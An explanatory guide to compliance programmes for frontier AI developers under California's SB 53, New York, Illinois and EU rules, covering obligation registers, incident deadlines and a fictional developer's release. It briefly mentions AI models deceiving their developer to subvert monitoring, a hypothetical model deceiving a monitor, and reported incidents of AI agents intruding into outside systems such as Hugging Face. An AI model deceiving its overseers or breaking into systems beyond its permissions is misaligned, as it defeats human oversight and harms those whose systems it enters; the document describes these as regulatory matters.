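# Compliance Programmes for Frontier AI Safety: Governance, Internal Audit and Legal Obligations

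## What a compliance programme is and which AI developers need one

A compliance programme is the people, procedures and records a company uses to learn what the law requires, comply with it, and prove that it has complied. Banks, drug makers and defence contractors have run such programmes for decades, and the largest AI developers now need them too. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required these developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they limit catastrophic risks from their most powerful models. New York and Illinois have passed similar acts, and the European Union has its own rules.

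Publishing a framework is easier than following it. Someone has to know that a test is due before a release, someone has to run it, and a year later the company has to be able to show that the test came before the release.

### The seven elements

The description of a compliance programme that American companies know best comes from criminal sentencing rules. In 1991 the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, issued its first rules for convicted organisations, with lighter fines for those that had tried to police themselves. The commentary to those rules defined the features of a good programme. In 2004 the Commission's *Amendment 673* turned these features into a separate guideline, section 8B2.1, and added duties for the board of directors.

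The U.S. Sentencing Commission's current *Chapter 8* (2025) lists seven minimum elements of a compliance programme. They are written for criminal conduct, so an AI developer would substitute "breach of the safety statutes or of our own framework".

1. Standards and procedures that can prevent and detect violations. At an AI company these would include the published framework and the internal instructions that turn it into tasks.
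2. Oversight and ownership. The board must know what the programme contains and how it works. A named senior person carries overall responsibility, and whoever runs the programme from day to day needs adequate resources, real authority and direct access to the board.
3. Care over who holds power. The company must try to keep people with a history of illegal or otherwise incompatible conduct out of positions of substantial authority.
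4. Training suited to each role, for directors as well as staff.
5. Monitoring, auditing and a reporting channel. Employees must be able to report a problem or ask for guidance without fear of retaliation, anonymously if the company so chooses.
6. Incentives and discipline, including discipline for people who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect a violation.
7. A response once a violation comes to light: repairing the harm, and changing the programme so that the same thing does not happen again.

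The company must also assess its risks periodically and adjust all seven elements to what it finds. For example, the commission says that a firm whose salespeople can set prices must guard against price-fixing in particular. For a developer whose engineers work all day with unreleased models, the comparable risk is in its own use of those models.

The incentive works through a points system. A convicted organisation starts with a culpability score of 5, and a higher score means a larger fine. An effective programme takes off 3 points. Reporting the offence promptly and before an investigation is imminent, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility together take off 5. The company loses the 3-point credit if it unreasonably delays its report. It usually also loses the credit if a senior executive took part in the offence, condoned it or chose not to know about it. Even then, the company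 can keep the credit if, among other conditions, the people running the programme report directly to the board and the programme detected the offence before outsiders did.

This arithmetic does not apply to SB 53, whose penalties are civil, and federal prosecutors have their own tests. AI developers can still borrow the structure, along with the commission's acknowledgement that failing to prevent one offence does not by itself prove a programme ineffective.

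### Three lines, and one release

The seven elements do not specify who checks whom. Many large companies decide this using the "three lines" model, in which the teams whose work creates a risk are responsible for it, separate staff oversee those teams, and an independent internal audit unit tests the work of both and reports to the board.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The release team is responsible for that risk. It runs the test, strengthens the safeguards if the result is bad, and writes up what it did. A compliance officer outside the team compares the write-up with the framework, checks that the transparency report (the public document that must accompany a new frontier model) is complete, and can withhold sign-off. Six months later, an internal auditor who had no part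 in the release selects it as part of a sample and asks for dated evidence showing whether the test finished before the sign-off, whether the team tested the version that customers received, and whether anybody overruled the compliance officer, and on what grounds.

The compliance officer's job is arguably the hardest of these to fill at an AI company, because few people outside the research teams can tell a good test of dangerous capabilities from a poor one. An officer who must rely on the release team's judgement is not much of a check on that team. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers divides responsibilities in a similar way. According to a summary by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, companies that sign the code must give resources to the people responsible for oversight, ownership, support, monitoring and assurance.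 Ownership corresponds roughly to the release team, support and monitoring to the compliance staff, assurance to internal audit, and oversight to the board.

### Auditing a company and evaluating a model

People in the field use "audit" loosely for any outside scrutiny, which confuses audits with evaluations. In an evaluation, testers set a model tasks to learn what it can do, or what it will do under pressure. An audit compares what a company's people did with what the law and the company's own framework required. According to METR, the auditor in the yearly outside audit that Illinois will require checks whether the developer followed the required processes, "not whether the models are safe".

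An evaluator needs access to the model itself, sometimes with most of its safeguards removed, as well as computing power and time. METR notes that the European code recommends at least twenty business days. An auditor instead needs sign-off records, test logs, meeting minutes and interviews.

Audits and evaluations can also give opposite results. A developer might set its danger threshold very high, follow its procedures exactly and release a model that outside evaluators find alarming. The developer would pass an audit, so a clean audit is weak evidence that a model is safe. Another developer might skip a promised test on a model that turns out to be harmless. An auditor would still have to record a breach, so a reassuring evaluation is weak evidence that a company keeps its commitments. The two activities do overlap, since an auditor can confirm that an evaluation took place and that the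 company reported the result accurately.

### How voluntary promises became binding

The frameworks that auditors would now check began as voluntary documents. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical policy names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, commits the company to testing for them, and sets out the security and safeguards that must be in place once a model comes close to having them. The commitments varied, with nine of the twelve policies setting capability thresholds and eight stating conditions under which the company would halt development.

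A company that broke such a policy risked embarrassment, and perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers, but no American statute aimed at catastrophic AI risk required it to keep its promise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt to regulate these models, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a working group to craft a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that, because companies hold most of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get the power to check their claims. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July 2025, and Newsom signed it in September.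 The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted it as the first of the few state bills on catastrophic AI risk to become law.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The legislature justified the law by saying that developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

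Because each company writes its own framework, the same conduct can break the law at one company and not at another. For example, one framework might promise outside testing of every new model, while another promises it "where appropriate". If both companies skip the testing for a release, the first has breached its framework and therefore the act, but the second very likely has not. The act lists topics that every framework must address, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification. Even so, a careful lawyer now has much more reason to prefer vague promises than when the promises were voluntary.

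According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a July 2025 draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final act does not require these audits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
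| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | California's working group publishes its report |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models begin |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office gains power to enforce its rules |
| 4 December 2026 | Anthropic discloses that most of its 2026 models fall below California's compute threshold |

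The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

### Who is covered

California's act defines its scope by training compute and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish and follow a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information with each release and report critical safety incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

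The act does not create a public list of covered companies. In its July 2026 summary, METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, "and others", as developers governed by the California, New York, Illinois and EU rules, so those four are the safest examples for late 2026. Whether a developer has published a framework is weak evidence of whether it is covered, since the twelve publishers METR lists include firms such as Cohere and Magic that may never have trained a model of the required size. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA easily exceed the revenue threshold, so their coverage depends on how much computing power went into their largest models, which developers seldom disclose.

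The compute line can miss models that advance the state of the art. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. At the same time, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published the curve of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic's compute figures include later stages of training, according to a clarification relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One commenter there inferred that the Mythos and Fable models probably did exceed the line.

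If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the duties to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report incidents concern frontier models, so a covered company can have powerful models that fall outside them. The act's protections for employees who report dangers also cover the company's smaller general-purpose models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that reliance on the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, an intrusion involving a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

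The definitions may well change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations. A developer near the threshold needs to keep a running count of training operations for each model, because further training can push a model over the threshold after its first release.

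### Does a programme change anything?

Supporters of compliance programmes argue that they change how companies behave. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizational Guidelines* (2022) credits the sentencing rules with prompting companies to work hard at reducing misconduct. The Commission wrote those rules itself, and its claim is about companies' efforts rather than whether misconduct fell. John Bailey makes a related case for AI in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments.

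Sceptics expect compliance programmes to produce mostly paperwork. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Both criticisms are aimed at the law, and a company can comply fully with a weak law. A more serious worry about the programme itself is that compliance staff could assemble a complete, signed file for every release without changing what the company releases.

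A company's records can help show whether its compliance programme changes what the company does. The programme made a difference if a failed check delayed a release, or if the company's own staff found a breach before a journalist or regulator did. The records are harder to interpret if the officer who signs off on releases has never refused one, because the release teams may do careful work or the officer may have no real power to refuse.

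## California: turning SB 53 into a register of obligations

To prove that it has complied with a law, a company first needs a list of its duties under that law, which compliance staff call an obligation register. Each row holds one duty, with the event that triggers it, the deadline, the person responsible and the proof the company will keep. SB 53 suits this method because it is short. The chapter on AI developers in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) runs to about seven pages and yields ten rows, and the act's separate rules on employees who report dangers add a few more.

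The person compiling the register searches the act for "shall" and "shall not", gives each duty a row, and splits the row wherever the deadline or the class of company differs. Lawyers' summaries are a risky substitute for the text. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), for example, says that developers must update their frameworks within 30 days of any material change. The act actually requires developers to publish the new version of a framework within 30 days of materially changing the framework itself. The same article treats the 24-hour emergency report as a faster version of the ordinary incident report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Under the act, the emergency warning goes to whichever authority suits the incident, which may be the police. A company that relied on the summary might therefore contact the wrong office.

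In the table, "all" means every frontier developer and "large" means only those above the $500 million revenue line.

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | Deadline | Owner | Proof kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, follow and publish a framework on ten topics | Large | Becoming a large frontier developer | No grace period | Chief compliance officer | Approved text, dated copy of the web page, evidence for each promise |
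| Review the framework and update it as appropriate | Large | Passage of time | At least once a year | Chief compliance officer | Dated review memo, even if nothing changes |
| Publish a changed framework with a justification | Large | Material modification of the framework | 30 days | General counsel | Comparison of versions, approval record, dated copy of the web page |
| Publish a basic transparency report | All | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | Release lead | Report and deployment log, both with times |
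| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large | Same | Same | Head of safety | Full assessments, outside evaluators' reports |
| Send Cal OES a summary of risk from internal use | Large | Passage of time | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule notified in writing | Head of safety | Submission receipt, underlying assessment |
| Report a critical safety incident to Cal OES | All | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Incident lead | Timeline from the first alert, submission receipt |
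| Warn an appropriate authority of imminent danger | All | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Duty officer | Call log, name of the authority |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or, if large, about following the framework | All, in part large | Any statement | Always | General counsel | Evidence behind each statement |
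| Explain redactions and keep the unredacted text | All | Redacting a document that the act requires | Explanation on publication, text for five years | Records manager | Original text, reason, earliest disposal date |

The owners are suggestions, because the act does not name a responsible officer. In a January 2026 checklist for companies' general counsel, Gray and Noveroske recommend that a single executive own compliance and accurate reporting, and that the general counsel review the framework, the transparency reports and the incident reports. Each row can still have its own owner, provided that the executive answers for the whole register and every owner has a deputy, since a 24-hour deadline can easily fall on a Sunday.

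### The framework's ten topics

The first row is the largest, since a large developer's framework must describe its approach to all of the following:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards according to the results;
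4. reviewing the results and the safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. revising the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
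9. governing itself internally so that all of this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The act requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard. The demanding obligations come from what the developer writes in its framework. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) stress that these commitments are legally binding. Each commitment therefore needs its own row in the register, and a long framework may well produce more rows than the statute does.

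A company might promise, under the seventh topic, that two people must approve any access to unreleased weights. The trigger is a request for access, the deadline is before access begins, the owner is the head of security, and the proof is a log with two names against each entry. If an entry has only one name, the company has breached its framework, even if nobody stole anything.

The register should also include vague promises. If a company says in its framework that it uses outside evaluators "where appropriate", it should record, for each model, whether outside evaluation was appropriate and why. Otherwise it cannot show that it ever applied that policy.

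### Releases and internal use

The basic transparency report is easy to produce. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer also summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the technical document that most developers already publish with a model, is enough if it contains all of this.

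Deploying a model triggers the duty to publish the report. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to an outside party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, so an outside safety tester can have it weeks before the developer publishes the report. A "preview" for paying customers is harder to classify, but if they are using the model for their ordinary work, the developer should probably treat the preview as deployment.

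A separate row of the register covers models that stay inside the company. Every three months, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its framework must also describe how it assesses this risk, so a company that promised regular assessments and skipped one has breached its framework, even if a literal reading of the reporting duty leaves it with nothing to send that quarter. A company that made no assessment can send Cal OES a short notice saying so and giving the reason, which takes little effort and leaves a record.

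The act also does not set a start date for the three-month period, so a company has to choose one or write to Cal OES with another reasonable schedule. A schedule tied to large training runs might suit the work better than a calendar-based one, but it would need a maximum gap to remain reasonable.

### Incidents

The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
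- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the last of these can arise before anyone has suffered harm. A theft of weights that injures nobody is not reportable under the first, however serious for the company. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the intrusion into Hugging Face that year, by AI agents OpenAI was testing, fell below the reporting threshold.

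The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour duty, so lawyers could argue over whether an emergency call to the police replaces the report to Cal OES. A cautious company would do both. Filing early carries little risk, since the developer may amend its report when it learns more. The act also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, and the register can list these reports as voluntary.

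Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. However, Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, so the incident lead should write with those readers in mind as well.

### False statements and penalties

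The ban on false statements covers blog posts, interviews and testimony as well as formal documents. An exception applies to statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a chief executive tells a journalist that the company tests every model before its own staff use it, unaware that the testing team dropped the practice in January. She spoke in good faith, but whether her statement was reasonable depends on what she did to check it. An email exchange with the testing team that morning would help her show that it was.

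The exception applies only to statements. A company that honestly miscounts the days and files an incident report late has still violated the act, although the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

The penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek and only from a large developer, has four possible grounds:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document;
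- making a prohibited statement;
- failing to report an incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

Two obligations in the register, the yearly review and the five-year retention of redacted text, don't clearly fall under any of the four grounds, but a company shouldn't treat either as optional. If its framework promises a yearly review, as most presumably will, missing one breaches the framework. A developer that has thrown away the original text will struggle to show that a redaction was necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

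A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A single penalty is a weak deterrent, so the act's effect largely depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer skips a promised test on five releases, the act has no rule for deciding whether that is one violation or five. The register should list five violations, because each release had its own trigger and deadline.

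### Terms the company must define for itself

Several deadlines depend on words that the act leaves open to interpretation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General make rules, but the final version dropped that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations concern only the definitions of who and what the act covers. Each company therefore has to choose its own readings and record them, with reasons and a date, before a case arises, because a reading first written down after a missed deadline is unlikely to be convincing.

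Gray and Noveroske single out "discover" as an undefined term in SB 53. Suppose an automated monitor flags odd behaviour by a model on 3 May 2027. On 10 May an engineer concludes that the model had been deceiving the monitor, and on 20 May a lawyer concludes that the episode meets the statutory definition. The 15-day reporting deadline would be 18 May if counted from the alert, 25 May from the engineer's finding, or 4 June from the lawyer's. Counting from the lawyer's finding lets a company postpone its own deadline by delaying legal review, while counting from the alert would start the clock on many false alarms. The engineer's finding looks like the best general rule, with a limit of a few days on how long an alert can wait for an engineer. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, so the state may hear of an incident before the company decides that it has discovered one.

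The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has been **"substantially modified"**, so the developer writes its own test and is then bound by it. Suppose an update ships on 1 June that raises the model's score on a dangerous-capability test but uses less than a tenth of the original training compute. If the framework counts any update that raises such a score, the transparency report is due by 1 June. If it counts only updates that use more than a tenth of the original training compute, there may be no report due until the next new model in the autumn. The developer should compare each version with the last one that had a report, because a series of small updates could change a model greatly even if no version differs enough from the previous one to meet the test.

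Correcting a spelling mistake in the framework is not a **"material modification"**, and raising a danger threshold surely is. Small wording changes are harder to classify, since changing "will" to "aim to" can turn a commitment into a goal. If an editor makes that change on 1 July and treats it as minor, and an auditor decides on 20 August that it was material, the company is already 20 days past the 31 July publication deadline. The company also needs a rule for when the 30 days start. If the board approves a change on 10 March that takes effect on 1 April, counting from approval is safer because it puts the deadline at 9 April rather than 1 May.

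The framework must describe a review of risks and safeguards as part of the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company. If 20 researchers start using a new model on 1 February and the whole engineering department gets it on 1 March, a company that counts users might schedule the review before 1 March. A company that looks at what the model can do might schedule it before 1 February, since 20 researchers who let a model run experiments unattended may create more risk than 2,000 who use it to draft emails. A definition based on the model's permissions as well as the number of users seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

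### A framework change and a release, step by step

Larkfield is a fictional large frontier developer. In its published framework, it promises outside testing of every new or substantially modified model. On 10 March 2027 its board approves a revision, effective immediately, that limits outside testing to models above a certain internal risk score. On 24 March Larkfield plans to release an updated version of its main model, which it has trained further to operate computers. The update scores below that threshold, so no outside tester has tested it.

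The compliance officer opens the row for framework changes on 10 March. Dropping a safeguard is a material change on any sensible reading, so Larkfield must publish the new version and its justification by 9 April. The update also raised the model's score on a hacking test, so the model counts as substantially modified under Larkfield's own criteria. The officer therefore also opens the two transparency-report rows, which have a deadline of 24 March.

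Although each deadline looks easy to meet, the two together cause trouble because on 24 March the website could still show the old promise of outside testing. The act does not settle whether a revised framework binds the company from its adoption or from its publication. If the old version still applies, the release breaches it. If the transparency report says that Larkfield followed its published framework, that statement is false, and it would be hard to call it reasonable because the compliance officer had both versions.

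Larkfield could delay the release or send the model to outside testers after all. It chooses to publish the new framework on 22 March, 18 days before the statutory deadline.

| Date | Register row | Who signs | What leaves the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2027 | Framework change opens | Compliance officer, who records why the change is material | Nothing |
| 22 March 2027 | Framework change closes | General counsel | New framework and justification, on the website |
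| 24 March 2027 | Both transparency-report rows open and close; redaction row opens | Head of safety for the risk summaries, compliance officer for the release | Transparency report, on the website, with one security passage removed and the reason given |
| 30 April 2027 | Internal-use summary | Head of safety | Summary to Cal OES, covering staff use of the updated model since February |
| 24 March 2032 | Redaction row may close | Records manager | Nothing |

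The 30 April date assumes that Larkfield sent its previous summary on 31 January. The summary is the only item in the register that Larkfield must send to the state, since the act requires framework changes and transparency reports to be published but not filed. Larkfield also needs to decide whether the board's review on 10 March counts as the yearly review. If the board reconsidered the whole framework, the next review is due by 10 March 2028, but the old review date stands if it looked only at the clause on outside testing.

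The justification is the document most likely to embarrass Larkfield. The company has to tell the public why fewer of its models will go to outside testers, and the true reason may well be to release faster. The act does not define what counts as a good reason, but its ban on misleading statements also applies to the justification. The minutes of the 10 March meeting should therefore give the same reason as the website.

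### The law in practice

Cal OES had no finished reporting system when the act took effect, and Gray and Noveroske wrote in late January 2026 that it offered only interim contact details. It now runs a secure online portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially and developers can submit their internal-use summaries. The act requires the incident form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. An incident lead can keep a draft with those headings ready.

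From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Because there are so few large developers, readers may learn little from the aggregate figures beyond whether anyone filed a report.

The act gives Cal OES one power to make rules. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to California's rules and is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated federal standard then counts as complying with California's incident rules for as long as it meets that standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates the California act. Federal rules of this kind were still being developed in autumn 2026. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming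 a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices the next day. A developer can add a row for this route to its register now and leave it inactive until Cal OES designates a federal standard.

California also gives developers little guidance on what evidence to keep. The five-year retention rule covers only redacted text, and no similar rule covers test logs, approvals or incident records. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require incident reports without specifying what evidence developers must preserve. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify it. In the meantime, a company could keep every item in the register's last column for five years, which is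 simpler than having to settle later which logs mattered.

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues treat several of these gaps as choices that California has yet to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They urge the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their proposals may have some influence with the state because one member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES. Another has joined Anthropic, which the act regulates.

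### What may change

The two AI audit bills that Governor Newsom signed in 2026 do not change a developer's duties under SB 53. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme of state-recognised verification organisations, with criteria due by 1 May 2027, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither bill requires a developer to undergo an audit.

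California is considering larger changes. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which include baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a company's legal duties depend unusually heavily on its own drafting, and state-set standards would reduce that dependence.

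On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53 (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would replace the revenue test for large developers with one based on spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally, and large ones would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and that Attorney General Rob Bonta co-sponsors it. Bonta would be the one to sue under the present act, so his support suggests that he finds its powers too weak.

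AB 1 is still a bill, and the new session's main work begins on 4 January 2027. California laws ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, so Larkfield's dates in March and April would most likely fall under the current law. An urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, could make the changes take effect sooner.

The bill would affect the incident rows most. The 15-day deadline would become 24 hours, and the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger would become one hour. In the May example, the deadline is ten days later if it runs from the lawyer's finding instead of the engineer's. Under AB 1, a company that waited for its lawyer's finding before starting the report would already have missed the deadline based on the engineer's finding by more than a week.

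## New York, Illinois and the European Union: one programme for several laws

A register built for California already covers most of what New York and Illinois require. Both states copied California's compute and revenue thresholds, its four kinds of critical safety incident and most of its duties, often word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three acts as versions of one template. They differ mainly in their deadlines, the filings they require and the officials who receive those filings. The European Union's rules developed separately and apply more widely, so a company needs new tests for them as well as new dates.

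### New York: an office that can write rules

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but she objected that its duties were too broad and not specific enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed changes with the legislature. The amending bill, New York State Senate *S. 8828*, replaces the original text with one close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer that sells to the general public will find it hard to stay outside that scope.

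The act's main addition is a permanent supervisory office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the act, a general power that no Californian agency has under SB 53. It may also consider new reporting duties, such as providing further information after an incident or filing frameworks directly. New York's requirements can therefore grow without a new statute, so somebody at the company has to read the office's proposals.

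Some of the borrowed duties are stricter in New York. Its office must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas California requires only written notice. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Two sentences on the security of model weights might satisfy California's law but not New York's, although nobody will know how much detail New York requires until the office writes a rule or the state's Attorney General brings a case.

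A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did in the previous five years. The threshold for a publicly traded company is 50 per cent. The statement lasts two years, but the company must renew it sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially.

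This row probably belongs to the finance team. Suppose an investor in Larkfield, the fictional developer from the previous section, raises its stake from 4 to 6 per cent in a funding round. The safety staff may never hear of it, but the statement is out of date as soon as the round closes, and the act gives no grace period. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file a statement or correct false information. It will also publish a list of the companies that have filed, giving outsiders a register of large developers, which California lacks. Those companies share the office's running costs pro rata. The act does not specify the formula, but each share could be substantial because there are so few companies.

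New York requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. The 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has. The act joins these two starting points with "or", so counting from the earlier one is safer. This wording leaves much less room for the argument that arises in California over when a company "discovers" an incident. In the previous section's example, the engineer's finding on 10 May would put New York's deadline at 13 May, five days before the earliest of the three possible Californian dates.

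New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but up to $3 million for each later one. If a developer skips a promised test on five releases and a court counts five violations, the developer could pay up to $5 million in California and $13 million in New York.

### Illinois: most duties in 2027, the framework in 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Some of the act's duties start a year after the rest. Of these, Skadden's summary and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) name only the yearly outside audit, so a reader of either could easily conclude that the duty to have a framework starts in 2027.

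From 1 January 2028, section 10(a) of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework. The act sets no later date for incident reports, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, the ban on false statements or the protections for employees, so these start with the act on 1 January 2027.

The extra year helps developers less than it appears to. Almost any large developer will already have a framework online for California, and from January 2027 Illinois forbids false statements about following it. The penalty section takes effect on the same date and covers a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which the act defines broadly enough to include one written for another state. The more natural reading is that Illinois cannot penalise a breach before its own duty on developers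 begins, but a cautious company would not rely on that reading.

Illinois also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The report goes to two recipients, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the state's Attorney General, so the register needs a receipt from each. The disclosure statement resembles New York's but must be renewed every year. Large developers must also provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form, so a system card written for human readers may need an accompanying data file. As in New York, penalties are up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

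### The European Union: a lower threshold and a higher standard

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act has no revenue test. The Claude models that Anthropic placed below 10^26 operations may therefore be subject to the European rules but not to most of the American ones. A register that covers both sets of rules needs a scope entry for each model as well as for the company.

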